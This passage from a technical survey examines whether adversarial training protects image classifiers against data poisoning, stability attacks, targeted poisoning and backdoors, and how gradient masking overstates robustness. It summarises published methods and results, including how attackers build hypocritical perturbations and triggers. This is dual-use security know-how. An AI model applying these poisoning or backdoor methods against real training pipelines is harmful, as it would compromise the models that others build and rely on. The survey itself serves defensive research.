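For the two older attacks, a defence budget much smaller than the attack budget is enough. A budget of 1/255 recovered 92.16% accuracy against Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples, which had resisted the linear filter described earlier in the report. Tao and colleagues found similar results when they limited the straight-line (ℓ2) distance between the original and altered images to 0.5. The best defence budget was about 0.4 for patterns shared by a class, 0.25 for changes specific to each image, and 0.1 for random patterns. Small budgets are therefore a sensible first choice for a trainer who wants only clean accuracy, since they also reduce it the least.

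Robust unlearnable examples withstand adversarial training at every budget in the table, but the largest of these is half the attack budget. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* explains why the noise needs the larger budget. If the training budget ρₐ is at least as large as the attack budget ρᵤ, the trainer's search can undo the noise completely, so the noise can't bring the loss below its value on the clean image. Theorem 1 rests on the same inequality.

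The protection's effect also depends on the share of images that have it. With 80% of the images protected and a defence budget of 4/255, accuracy was 88.09%, far above the 79.41% reached by training on the clean 20% alone, so the network had evidently learned from the protected images. With a defence budget of 2/255, accuracy was 82.98% with the protected images and 83.37% without them, so they contributed nothing. A company that scrapes a partly protected collection could therefore still train a good model, but it would need the larger budget to benefit from the protected images.

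The choice of network can also affect accuracy. With a defence budget of 4/255, a DenseNet-121 reached 81.48% on the protected images, close to its 83.27% on unprotected ones, while a ResNet-50 reached only 40.65% with the same noise. The paper doesn't establish why the two networks differ.

### Poison that lowers robustness instead

All these experiments measured clean accuracy, although people usually train adversarially to get a model that resists altered inputs. In 2022, Tao and colleagues asked whether adversarial training still produces a robust model when the training data is poisoned. They call an attempt to prevent that robustness a stability attack. One of their examples is an organisation that releases a dataset for others to examine but doesn't want competitors to build a robust model from it.

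They strengthen the non-robust features, and call this a hypocritical perturbation because it looks helpful. In the model with 10,000 weak features, the attacker moves every feature towards the correct class by 0.04, its full budget. This raises the strong feature's mean from 1 to 1.04 and each weak feature's mean from 0.02 to 0.06.

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.04 then subtracts 0.04 from each mean, leaving 1 and 0.02. These are the means of the original clean data, because the attacker had already raised each mean by the same 0.04. The trainer therefore gets the classifier that ordinary training would have produced on the clean data. It correctly classifies 98.7% of clean inputs but only 8.7% of inputs under an attack of 0.04.

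The table shows the effect of larger defence budgets against this poison. "Remaining mean" is a feature's mean after the subtraction, and a feature whose remaining mean is zero gets no weight.

| Defence budget | Remaining mean of the strong feature | Remaining mean of each weak feature | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under an attack of 0.04 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 98.7 | 8.7 |
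| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 98.3 | 22.8 |
| 0.06 | 0.98 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.96 | 0 | 84.1 | 83.1 |

The trainer has to cancel both the 0.04 that the attacker added and the 0.02 that was already there, so the smallest sufficient budget is 0.06. Tao and colleagues prove more generally that, with an attack budget of ε and weak features of mean η, a defence budget of ε + η gives the robust classifier, and any smaller budget leaves the classifier relying on all the weak features.

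Pushing the features away from the correct class does not cause this harm. If the attacker lowers the means to 0.96 and −0.02, a defence budget of 0.04 still removes the weak features and leaves the strong one. This explains why poisons that are very effective against ordinary training can be nearly useless as stability attacks.

To choose how to alter real images, the attacker needs a model that shows which features to strengthen. An ordinary network is a poor choice because it relies on patterns that even tiny alterations destroy. Tao and colleagues instead trained a network adversarially for ten epochs with a small perturbation budget of 2/255. They then altered each training image by at most 8/255 to minimize this network's loss on the correct label.

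The next table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, of a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on the altered data, averaged over three runs. The defence and the test-time attacks both had a budget of 8/255.

| Poison in the training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.17 | 46.99 |
| Feng and colleagues' generator | 81.25 | 44.79 |
| Huang and colleagues' noise | 83.67 | 47.25 |
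| Fowl and colleagues' adversarial examples | 77.35 | 46.13 |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 85.63 | 33.09 |
| Hypocritical perturbations | 87.60 | 32.79 |

Hypocritical perturbations cut robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.99% to 32.79% while raising clean accuracy from 82.17% to 87.60%. These perturbations accounted for random crops and flips, and a simpler version that did not left robust accuracy at 35.44%. The older poisons had little effect on robustness, as the theory predicts for adversarial examples.

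Robust unlearnable examples did almost as much damage as hypocritical perturbations. Their designers had built them to lower clean accuracy and hadn't measured robustness, but at equal budgets the examples lowered robustness and failed to lower clean accuracy. They also took about 22 hours to make, compared with 36 minutes for hypocritical perturbations.

The simpler version of the attack also worked on other datasets. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.50% to 35.43%, and on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 it fell from 24.30% to 18.74%. Clean accuracy rose in both cases. Poison made with a ResNet-18 also lowered the robustness of five other architectures, so the attacker doesn't have to know which network the trainer will use.

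Tao and colleagues checked their explanation with Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelling experiment. When they used the poisoned network to make the mislabelled images, a new network trained on those images scored 56.77% on clean test images. When they used a network adversarially trained on unpoisoned data instead, the score was 27.46%. The poisoned network had therefore learned much more from non-robust features.

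A company that compares models by clean accuracy could easily miss this attack, because the poisoned model scores higher than the clean one. To detect the problem, the company would have to run a strong test-time attack and know how robust the model should be.

The attack also depends less on controlling all the data than attacks on clean accuracy do. When a fifth of the images were clean, accuracy under a twenty-step PGD attack was 43.66%. Training on the clean fifth alone gave 37.99%, and training on an entirely clean dataset gave 50.63%, about seven points higher than the mixed data.

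### Choosing the defence budget

For data in general, Tao and colleagues prove that a defence budget of 2ε is enough to keep the robustness guarantee against any poison of size ε. The proof extends the earlier one. Take any alteration δ of up to ε that a test-time attacker might make to the clean input xᵢ. From the poisoned input xᵢ + pᵢ, the trainer can reach xᵢ + δ by adding δ − pᵢ, whose size is at most 2ε. The search therefore covers everything that the test-time attacker could do, and

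max_{‖δ‖ ≤ 2ε} L(θ, xᵢ + pᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ≥ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

By the same reasoning, if a poisoner can change training inputs by up to ε and a test-time attacker can change later inputs by up to r, a defence budget of ε + r covers both. For example, with poison of 8/255, a trainer who cares only about clean accuracy needs a defence budget of at most 8/255, while one who also wants robustness to test-time changes of 8/255 needs at most 16/255.

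In practice, a somewhat smaller training budget was enough. Against the simpler hypocritical perturbations, Tao and colleagues got the best results from ordinary PGD training with a budget of 14/255. It raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44% back to 48.63%, but lowered clean accuracy from 88.07% to 80.00%. TRADES reached 47.83% under AutoAttack with a budget of 12/255. They recommend a training budget between 1.5 and 1.75 times the attack budget.

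Data augmentation helped less. Smoothing the images, the best of four kinds, raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 40.07%, and one kind lowered it slightly.

The trainer still has to guess the attack budget, because poisoned data isn't labelled with it. Trying several defence budgets means repeating a slow training procedure, and Tao and colleagues say that large budgets may require many more training examples. The trainer also needs clean data to judge the results, because the model that relies most on the strengthened features would tend to look best on a poisoned validation set.

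### When the loss can't be made small

Theorem 1 shows that the clean loss is at most the adversarial loss on the poisoned data, but it doesn't guarantee that any model can achieve a low adversarial loss. An attacker can make the bound useless, though still true, by choosing poison on which every model has a high adversarial loss.

Suppose each input is a single number, and clean inputs lie at −0.05 in one class and 0.05 in the other. Adversarial training on clean data with a defence budget of 0.04 is easy, because the worst versions of the inputs are at −0.01 and 0.01, and a boundary at 0 still separates them.

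A poisoner with the same budget of 0.04 could move the training inputs to −0.01 and 0.01. The trainer's search can then move inputs of the first class up to 0.03 and those of the second down to −0.03, so the two ranges overlap. A boundary at 0 misclassifies every worst-case input. A model that gives the same answer to every input misclassifies only half of them, and no model can do better. Adversarial training can therefore select this model, although its clean accuracy is 50%. The theorem still holds, since the clean and adversarial errors are both 50% and it only requires the clean error to be no higher. Ordinary training on the same poisoned data would have put the boundary at 0 and classified all the clean inputs correctly.

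In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged the consensus that poison can hardly harm an adversarially trained model if the defence budget is at least as large as the attack budget. They altered real images to make the features of different classes overlap. Li and colleagues describe two versions of the attack, both based on the features that a network computes from an image. One pushes every image away from the average features of its own class, and the other pulls each image towards the average features of the nearest other class.

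With equal attack and defence budgets, the attack lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by about 13 percentage points. Under ordinary training, an attack with the same budget can reduce accuracy to below 10%. Adversarial training is therefore a strong but incomplete defence of clean accuracy at equal budgets.

Wen and colleagues also found that non-robust and robust features play different roles in ordinary and adversarial training, which fits the examples above. An ordinary model is easiest to poison through the non-robust features it relies on. An adversarially trained model ignores most of those, so the attacker has to interfere with robust features, which small changes can only partly disturb. Wen and colleagues showed that a hybrid attack can poison both kinds of model at once, which is useful to an attacker who doesn't know how the victim will train.

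Methods for protecting scraped images have changed in a similar way. Li and colleagues describe a later scheme that hides whole meaningful images inside the protected ones, because common data augmentation easily disrupts noise made of low-level patterns.

### Changes outside the budget

A pixel budget also doesn't describe every alteration. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) attach a small visible sticker to every training image to lower both clean and robust accuracy. The sticker covers few pixels but can change each of them by far more than 8/255, so the trainer's search can't remove it and Theorem 1 doesn't apply at that budget. The attacker knows that the victim will use adversarial training, but not which network. The researchers report that adversarial training can still be poisoned, but acknowledge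 that a trainer who knew of the attack could adapt. Anyone looking at the images would see the stickers, which the researchers suggest could also serve as a notice against unauthorised collection.

A trainer who knows where the misleading pattern lies can set different limits on adversarial changes for different parts of the image, instead of raising or lowering one limit everywhere. Tao and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial images, each with a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so ordinary networks learn to read the digit and ignore the photograph. An earlier group had tried adversarial training with a limit of 0.3 on every pixel. When they replaced the digits with random ones, accuracy was 49% to 52%, about the same as guessing.

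Tao and colleagues let the search change the digit without limit but not change the photograph at all. The networks could no longer rely on the digit, and accuracy with random digits rose to between 89% and 91%. This worked because the researchers knew which half of the image held the shortcut, which a trainer who has collected poisoned images from strangers usually doesn't know.

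## Does adversarial training stop targeted poisoning and backdoors?

Ordinary adversarial training is an unreliable defence against targeted poisoning and backdoors. In some tests it stopped nearly all targeted attacks but greatly reduced accuracy on clean data, and it can make backdoors with a visible trigger easier to plant. A variant trains the model against simulated poisoning attacks instead of adversarial examples. It reduces accuracy less and has defended well against targeted poisoning, even when the attacker knew the defence and made the poisons on a network trained the same way, though those tests didn't cover every way an attacker might adapt.

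### Why the guarantee for clean accuracy isn't enough

The theorem in the previous section limits a model's average loss on clean data. A targeted attacker wants only one wrong answer, which lowers accuracy on 10,000 test images by 0.01 percentage points. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models already misclassify around 15% of clean images, so the theorem can't rule out an error on the attacker's target.

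A backdoor attacker also alters inputs after training, so robustness to altered inputs gives some protection. If a model classifies an image correctly under every alteration within a budget, a trigger within that budget can't change the answer. But the adversarially trained network in the previous section classified only 47% of images correctly under AutoAttack, so a small trigger could still work on more than half of them. The argument doesn't apply to a bright patch that changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255.

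### Training against simulated poisons

In ordinary adversarial training, the trainer looks for alterations that make the model misclassify the altered image itself. A targeted poison does its harm elsewhere, by changing the parameters so that the model misclassifies a different image. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, therefore changed the trainer's search. In every batch, the trainer carries out a poisoning attack on the current model and then trains the model to resist it. The trainer doesn't know the real target, so other training images stand in for it:

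1. Take a batch of images and put each one into a poison group with probability s. The rest are the stand-in targets.
2. Choose a wrong label for the stand-in targets. The version based on gradient matching uses the most common label in the poison group.
3. Alter the images in the poison group, within the defence budget, so that training on them would push the model towards the wrong label for the stand-in targets.
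4. Put the two groups back together, with all their original labels, and take an ordinary training step.
5. Start again with the next batch.

With a batch of 128 images and s = 0.75, about 96 become poisons and 32 become targets. If the most common label among the 96 is "dog", the trainer alters those images so that their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient from the 32 targets when all of them are labelled "dog". The model then trains on the altered images and the targets with their correct labels. One shared wrong label works better than random ones because the gradients for many different labels would largely cancel out.

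Step 3 lowers the gradient-matching objective B(δ) from earlier, with g_adv now standing for the gradient from the stand-in targets with the wrong label. Step 4 then lowers

Σ_targets L(θ, x, y) + Σ_poisons L(θ, x + δ, y),

where y is always the original label. The original attack took 250 steps to optimise its poisons, but the trainer takes only five in each batch. This is partly because the trainer has an advantage over a real attacker, who has to prepare the poisons on a substitute network. The trainer can use the actual model at its current stage of training.

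Some common forms of data augmentation are special cases of this method. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, is the case where the simulated attack overlays a faint copy of the target on each poison. Cutout is the case where the attack covers part of each image with a plain grey patch.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Geiping and colleagues tested the defence on a ResNet-18, usually over 20 trials with random targets. The targeted attacks could generally change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit. The table gives poison success rates in per cent, with s = 0.75. In the last column, the trainer always simulated gradient matching, whatever the real attack was.

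| Real attack | What the victim trained | No defence | Trainer simulates the same attack | Trainer simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| MetaPoison | Whole network from scratch | 69.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Whole network, fine-tuned | 80 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Feature collision | Last layer only | 100 | 15 | 0 |
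| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6 | 24.8 | 3.3 |

The defence greatly reduced every attack's success rate, and the trainer didn't have to guess which attack would be used. But 20 trials are too few to show that an attack never works. An attack with a true success rate of 14% would still fail in all 20 trials about 5% of the time. In a separate test with a different training setup, Convex Polytope's success rate fell only from 90% to 40%.

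When the network was trained from scratch, the defence lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to over four hours. Both effects occur even if nobody has poisoned the data. Unlike an availability attack, a targeted attack doesn't noticeably lower accuracy, so the trainer can't rely on a drop in accuracy to detect it and has to use the defence all the time.

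The researchers also plotted the networks' features to see why the attacks failed. The poisons no longer gathered around the target. When a poison did come close, the defended network classified it as the target's class, despite its label. In effect, the network treated the poison as mislabelled instead of moving its decision boundary to fit the label.

The results for patches say less about adversarial training. Geiping and colleagues put a trigger of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of 5% of the training images, without changing their labels. When the trigger was a Firefox logo, it worked on 79.68% of test images. The trainer tried several ways of adding patches to the training images:

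- Random patches of noise lowered the success rate to 66.06%, although they lowered it to 29.77% when the trigger was itself a noisy checkerboard.
- Patches that the trainer optimised to be as harmful as possible left it at 79.86%.
- Patches cut from other training images lowered it to 25.62%, and clean accuracy fell only from 91.67% to 91.15%.

The third method is the same as CutMix, an existing form of data augmentation that also adjusts the labels to match the mixed images. It does not search for a worst case, and the method that did so failed. The improvement therefore comes from training on realistic patches, though the trigger still worked on a quarter of the images.

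### How the attacker adapted

Poisons made on an ordinary network can fail against a defended one just because the victim trained differently, as they might if the victim had changed the learning rate. To avoid this, Geiping and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defence and all its settings. The attacker trains a network with the same defence and makes the poisons on it. When the victim only fine-tunes a network or retrains its last layer, the attacker starts with an exact copy of the defended network.

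In another test, the attacker included simulated poisoning when searching for better poisons. This weakened the attack because the extra alterations hid the gradients the attacker needed.

These tests are much better than reusing old poisons, but they leave some attacks untested. The attacker had a better substitute network but pursued the same objectives as before, not a new one designed around the defence's weak points, such as targets unlike any of the stand-ins or poisons that a five-step search would miss. Each attack also searched from only one starting point, to save computation. The MetaPoison images came ready-made from an earlier study, so they weren't adapted to the defence, and neither were the two patches.

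The trainer generally simulated attacks under the same limit on pixel changes as the real attacks, so the results don't show what happens when an attacker exceeds that limit. The researchers varied the number of poisons, up to 10% of the training set, which is every image in one CIFAR-10 class. The defence still lowered the attack's success rate, but the attack worked more often as the number of poisons grew.

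### Comparison with other defences

The next table compares several defences against Bullseye Polytope when the victim retrains only the last layer. The attacker poisoned 1% of the images, with changes of up to 16/255.

| Defence | Poison success rate (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.97 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 5 | 77.80 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, budget 16/255 | 5 | 58.98 |
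| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 70 | 89.83 |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 10 | 88.64 |
| Filter: spectral signatures | 0 | 92.09 |
| Filter: activation clustering | 0 | 91.34 |
| Filter: Deep k-NN | 75 | 91.94 |
| Differentially private training, most noise | 85 | 69.78 |

Ordinary adversarial training and simulated poisons gave about the same protection, since the difference between 5% and 10% is one successful attack in 20 trials. Simulated poisons reduced accuracy far less, but they protected the model this well only when most of each batch went into the poison group. With s = 0.5, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

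Two of the filters did best on both measures. But this setting favours filters, because the 500 poisons cluster around one target, which makes them easy to find. Geiping and colleagues also gave spectral signatures and Deep k-NN the exact number of poisons, which a real defender wouldn't know. Against the Firefox patch, none of the three filters helped much, and the attack's success rate stayed between 77% and 87%.

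A network trained against simulated poisons can keep some of its protection after the victim retrains the last layer in the ordinary way. When the researchers tested this, the Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded in 20% of trials. Publishing such a network could therefore reduce the risk for users who know nothing about the defence.

In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) repeated the test of gradient matching on networks trained from scratch. The attack succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 60% with ordinary adversarial training and 0% with simulated poisons. Clean accuracy was 92.03% with ordinary adversarial training and 91.29% with simulated poisons. An accuracy of 92.03% is very high for ordinary adversarial training, which suggests that the defence budget was small. Geiping and colleagues found that an attacker can beat ordinary adversarial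 training with a small defence budget by adding adversarial noise to the images while optimising the poisons. This helps only if the defence budget is smaller than the attack budget.

Liu and colleagues also proposed a faster defence. Early in training, it finds the largest change to each image that barely affects the model's predictions. It adds this change to the image for the rest of training, along with fresh random noise each time. This disturbs the poisons, which depend on precise pixel values. Gradient matching again succeeded in none of the trials, clean accuracy was 91.52%, and training took 37 minutes instead of four and a half hours. When the victim retrained only the last layer, however, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and clean accuracy was 79.35%. Both figures are worse than Geiping and colleagues' results with simulated poisons.

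### Can adversarial training make backdoors easier to plant?

Weng, Lee and Wu reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training made models much more vulnerable to backdoors. They added a small patch to 5% of the training images, all correctly labelled and from the attacker's chosen class. Such an attack is usually weak. The table shows the percentage of patched test images that the model assigned to the attacker's class.

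| Dataset | Patch size in pixels | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 × 3 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 21 × 21 | 3.9 | 65.4 |

In these experiments, adversarial training made models more robust to altered inputs, as it usually does. On CIFAR-10, for example, it raised accuracy under PGD attack from 0% to 48.9%. But the same model was also easier to backdoor.

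Less conspicuous attacks also succeeded more often after adversarial training. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the success rate was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training. With a single-pixel trigger, the rates were 31.1% and 69.8%, respectively.

Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features each model uses. An adversarially trained model relies on robust features, and a bright patch that always appears with the same label is very robust. If the trigger changes a pixel by half the brightness scale, a training perturbation limited to 8/255 can undo only about 6% of that change, but it can completely reverse a faint pattern in the object itself.

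Adversarial training may also help the attacker. The clean-label backdoor described earlier first makes the object in each image harder to recognise. Adversarial training does much the same to every training image when it searches for the worst alteration, and if the alterations are kept small, they leave the patch almost intact.

Robust features can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial training also made a trigger more effective that Weng and colleagues describe as a non-robust pattern. The trigger only removed the blue from a small area of the image, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 33.5% to 72.4%.

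Weng and colleagues found the same effect with another training method, which makes it possible to prove, for many inputs, that no alteration within the budget will change the network's answer. On MNIST, this method raised the backdoor's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. A proof that a model withstands altered inputs therefore doesn't show that its training data was safe.

Adversarial training can also affect other defences. Two filters detected nearly all the poisoned ImageNet images when the attacker had changed the labels and the model was trained normally, but only about half when the labels were correct and the model was adversarially trained. Because both the attack and the training method differed, this comparison doesn't show how much adversarial training contributed to the drop.

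One defence reconstructs the trigger from the finished model, then trains the model to ignore it. After adversarial training, it reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 92.7% to 1.2% when the trigger was a complex watermark. After ordinary training with changed labels, it reduced the rate only from 99.7% to 39.3%. Because the labelling and the training method both differed, adversarial training may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result suggests that someone who uses adversarial training for robustness to altered inputs could remove a backdoor afterwards.

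Other researchers have planted backdoors in robust models. *Exposing Backdoors in Robust Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports an average success rate of 96% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of the triggers were confined to one spot and others were spread over the image.

Reviewers of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) accepted its finding but questioned the word "trade-off". According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the experiments show that robust models use different features and so more readily learn triggers that always appear with the same class. The evidence better supports this narrower claim, which doesn't imply that every gain in robustness must make every backdoor stronger.

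### Matching the alterations to the trigger

A 2022 reply is titled *Does adversarial robustness really imply backdoor vulnerability?* Experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) suggest that the answer depends on the defence budget and on the kind of alteration the trainer searches for.

They first repeated the attack with a small checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.5% of the images and leaving the labels correct. As Weng and colleagues had found, the attack's success rate rose with the defence budget, up to 12/255, where the trigger worked every time and clean accuracy was about 80%. With a budget of 16/255, the trigger hardly ever worked, but clean accuracy was only about 70%. A large enough budget can therefore reverse the effect, but few trainers would accept the loss of accuracy.

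Spatial adversarial training, which moves pixels a short distance instead of changing their brightness, worked much better. Gao and colleagues suggest that this breaks up the pattern in a patch, so the model can't learn to depend on it. Spatial training did little against a faint picture blended into the whole image, but ordinary adversarial training with a small budget stopped that attack. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, including those for random alterations that reduced clean accuracy by about as much.

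| Trigger | Alterations used in training | Poison success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | None | 100.00 | 94.82 |
| Checkerboard patch | Worst-case movement of pixels | 3.03 | 84.21 |
| Checkerboard patch | Random movement of pixels | 44.98 | 83.68 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | None | 98.47 | 94.50 |
| Faint picture over the whole image | Worst-case brightness changes, budget 4/255 | 4.56 | 87.17 |
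| Faint picture over the whole image | Random brightness changes | 56.86 | 86.92 |

In both cases, worst-case alterations protected far better than random ones for the same loss of accuracy, so searching for the worst case helped.

A trainer doesn't usually know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined the two kinds of alteration. Against seven versions of four backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the combined method reduced the attacks' average success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%, but average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. Clean accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, from about 76% to 56%, and one blended trigger still worked 22.88% of the time. Gao and colleagues report that the defence was also effective against an attacker who knew about it.

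A competing method repairs the model after training. On CIFAR-10, attacks still succeeded 7.77% of the time on average, but the model kept 88.20% accuracy on clean inputs. The method needs some trusted clean data, and a trainer who has such data might reasonably prefer it.

The combined method covers two families of trigger, and an attacker can look for a third. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Even though adversarial training is designed to resist such perturbations, it didn't reduce the backdoor's success rate in tests with three architectures on CIFAR-10, while it greatly improved accuracy under PGD. If the backdoor works on nearly every image, either the trigger is larger than the alterations in the PGD test or PGD failed to find it. In both cases, a good score under PGD doesn't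 show that a model is free of backdoors.

### Filters, private training and voting

Other defences limit the harm from poisoned examples without searching for the worst alterations. Filters try to remove the poisons before final training. Spectral signatures flags examples that stand out along the direction in which the features vary most. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups by their features and flags the smaller group. Deep k-NN flags examples whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours in feature space.

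All of these methods assume that poisons are a small minority of the data and look unusual in some measurable way. An attacker who knows the measure can design poisons that score as normal on it. Filters are easy to add to an existing system, but removing too many clean examples lowers accuracy.

Differentially private training keeps every example but limits how much each one can influence the model. The usual method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise before each update, so a few examples can't move the parameters far in a chosen direction. This also makes it harder for the model to learn from rare genuine examples, which helps explain the loss of accuracy. The protection weakens as the number of poisoned examples grows, because many small influences can add up.

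Geiping and colleagues tested a version of private training that needs less computation because it limits the gradient of the whole batch instead of each example's gradient. This gives a single example more influence than the usual method does, so their poor results may understate how well private training can work. Results also depend on the setting. When Liu and colleagues trained models from scratch, private training cut the success rate of gradient matching to 5%, though clean accuracy was only 75.70%.

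Partition-and-vote defences can prove that a prediction is safe. In a method by Levine and Feizi, the trainer divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and lets the models vote on every new input. As long as altering an example can't move it to another part, each poisoned example affects only one model. With k poisoned examples, the attacker can change at most k votes. Moving a vote from the winning class to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so the prediction can't change if

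lead > 2k.

Suppose 100 models vote on an image, with 60 votes for "bird" and 30 for "dog". Fourteen poisoned examples could at most change the result to 46 against 44, so the answer would still be "bird", but fifteen could produce a tie.

The certificate covers any change to those 14 examples, including their labels, and holds even if the attacker knows the defence. It also covers backdoors in a limited sense. If the lead on an image with a trigger is large enough, the poison can't have caused the model's answer. But the certificate guarantees only that the poison didn't change the answer, which could still be wrong. It doesn't cover altered inputs in general.

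The drawback is that each model trains on little data. The winning class needs a lead of more than 1,000 votes to withstand 500 poisoned images, which is 1% of CIFAR-10. That would require over 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 50 images. Such certificates are therefore most useful against a handful of poisons, whereas most of the experiments above involved hundreds.

### What newer tests have found

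In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most of the tests were too easy. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet. The vast majority of the papers tested only attacks that change the labels, and almost none tested against an attacker who knew the defence. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, many did much worse than the original papers reported.

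The research on adversarial training has some of the same weaknesses, and its most encouraging results come from datasets easier than ImageNet. Geiping and colleagues used correctly labelled poisons and tested against an attacker who knew the defence, but nearly all their results come from CIFAR-10. Gao and colleagues also used small images, and most of the attacks on their combined method changed the labels. Weng and colleagues tested correctly labelled poisons on ImageNet and found that adversarial training made the problem worse.

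More recent filters do well against older targeted attacks. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses a few training images that an expert has checked, including two known poisons. The filter removes other images that are more similar to the known poisons than to the checked clean images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, it reduced the success rate of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0% and that of gradient matching from 95% to 5%.

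A filter can lower an attack's success rate and still discard many clean images. Another filter, EPIC, also reduced gradient matching's success rate to 5%, but it discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images and caught only about 60 of the 500 poisons. *SAGE* discarded about 900 images and caught 480 poisons. Its main weakness is that someone has to find the first two poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons with small changes and correct labels.

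Newer backdoors are harder to filter out. One attack, Wicked Oddities, chooses which images to poison by how much each would help the attacker. With a blended trigger, it worked on 93.8% of test images without a defence and on 46.2% after SAGE had filtered the data. Activation clustering, which had stopped Bullseye Polytope completely in Geiping and colleagues' test, left the success rate at 93.8%. A filter called FLARE lowered it to 10.2%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.7% to 45.9%. Han and colleagues didn't compare these filters with ordinary adversarial training or simulated poisons, so it is unclear whether either would do better against Wicked Oddities.

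## How well does adversarial training hold against stronger attacks on inputs?

Adversarial training has held up much better than most other defences against altered inputs, even when researchers attacked it with full knowledge of the method. If nobody has tampered with the training data, the best models now correctly classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images under a strong attack that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The protection weakens quickly if the attacker makes larger changes or changes of another kind, and adversarial training still lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

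### How a weak attack overstates robustness

An attack can fail because no harmful alteration exists within the budget, or because the search missed one that does. Both failures look the same in a table of results, but the model is robust only in the first case. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) identifies gradient masking and obfuscation, which leave the attacker's search without a useful direction, as the most common reasons for incorrect claims of robustness.

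Masking can occur without changing any predictions. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If an image scores 10 for the correct class and 6 and 2 for two others, the correct class gets a probability of 0.98. If the model is then changed to multiply every score by 40, the scores become 400, 240 and 80. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every input, so the model has the same adversarial examples as before. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to the probabilities of the wrong classes, which are now around 10⁻⁷⁰ or less. 32-bit arithmetic rounds these probabilities, and therefore the gradient, to zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so it never leaves its starting point, and the model seems almost perfectly robust.

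In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described three sources of such "obfuscated gradients" and a way around each:

- Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding every pixel value to a multiple of 32. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when calculating the model's answer but ignore it when calculating the gradient.
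- Others change the image or the network at random, so each gradient points in a different direction. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
- Others pass the image through a very long calculation, such as repeated cleaning by a generative model, in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker can often restate the problem so that the search avoids the long calculation.

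Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training, as developed by Mądry and colleagues, was one of the two remaining defences. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attacks was about 47%, close to the figure originally reported.

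Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen newer defences. No single technique worked on all of them, and each attack had to target the part of the defence that mattered most. Designing such attacks is hard to automate. The best language-model agent in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. Those results date from early 2025, so current agents may do considerably better.

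A few simple checks can reveal gradient masking. An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace any image with any other, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one attack with this unlimited budget left a network that reads marks on ballots with 16% accuracy, so the attack was failing to find adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be from about 64% to 100%.

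### What AutoAttack does

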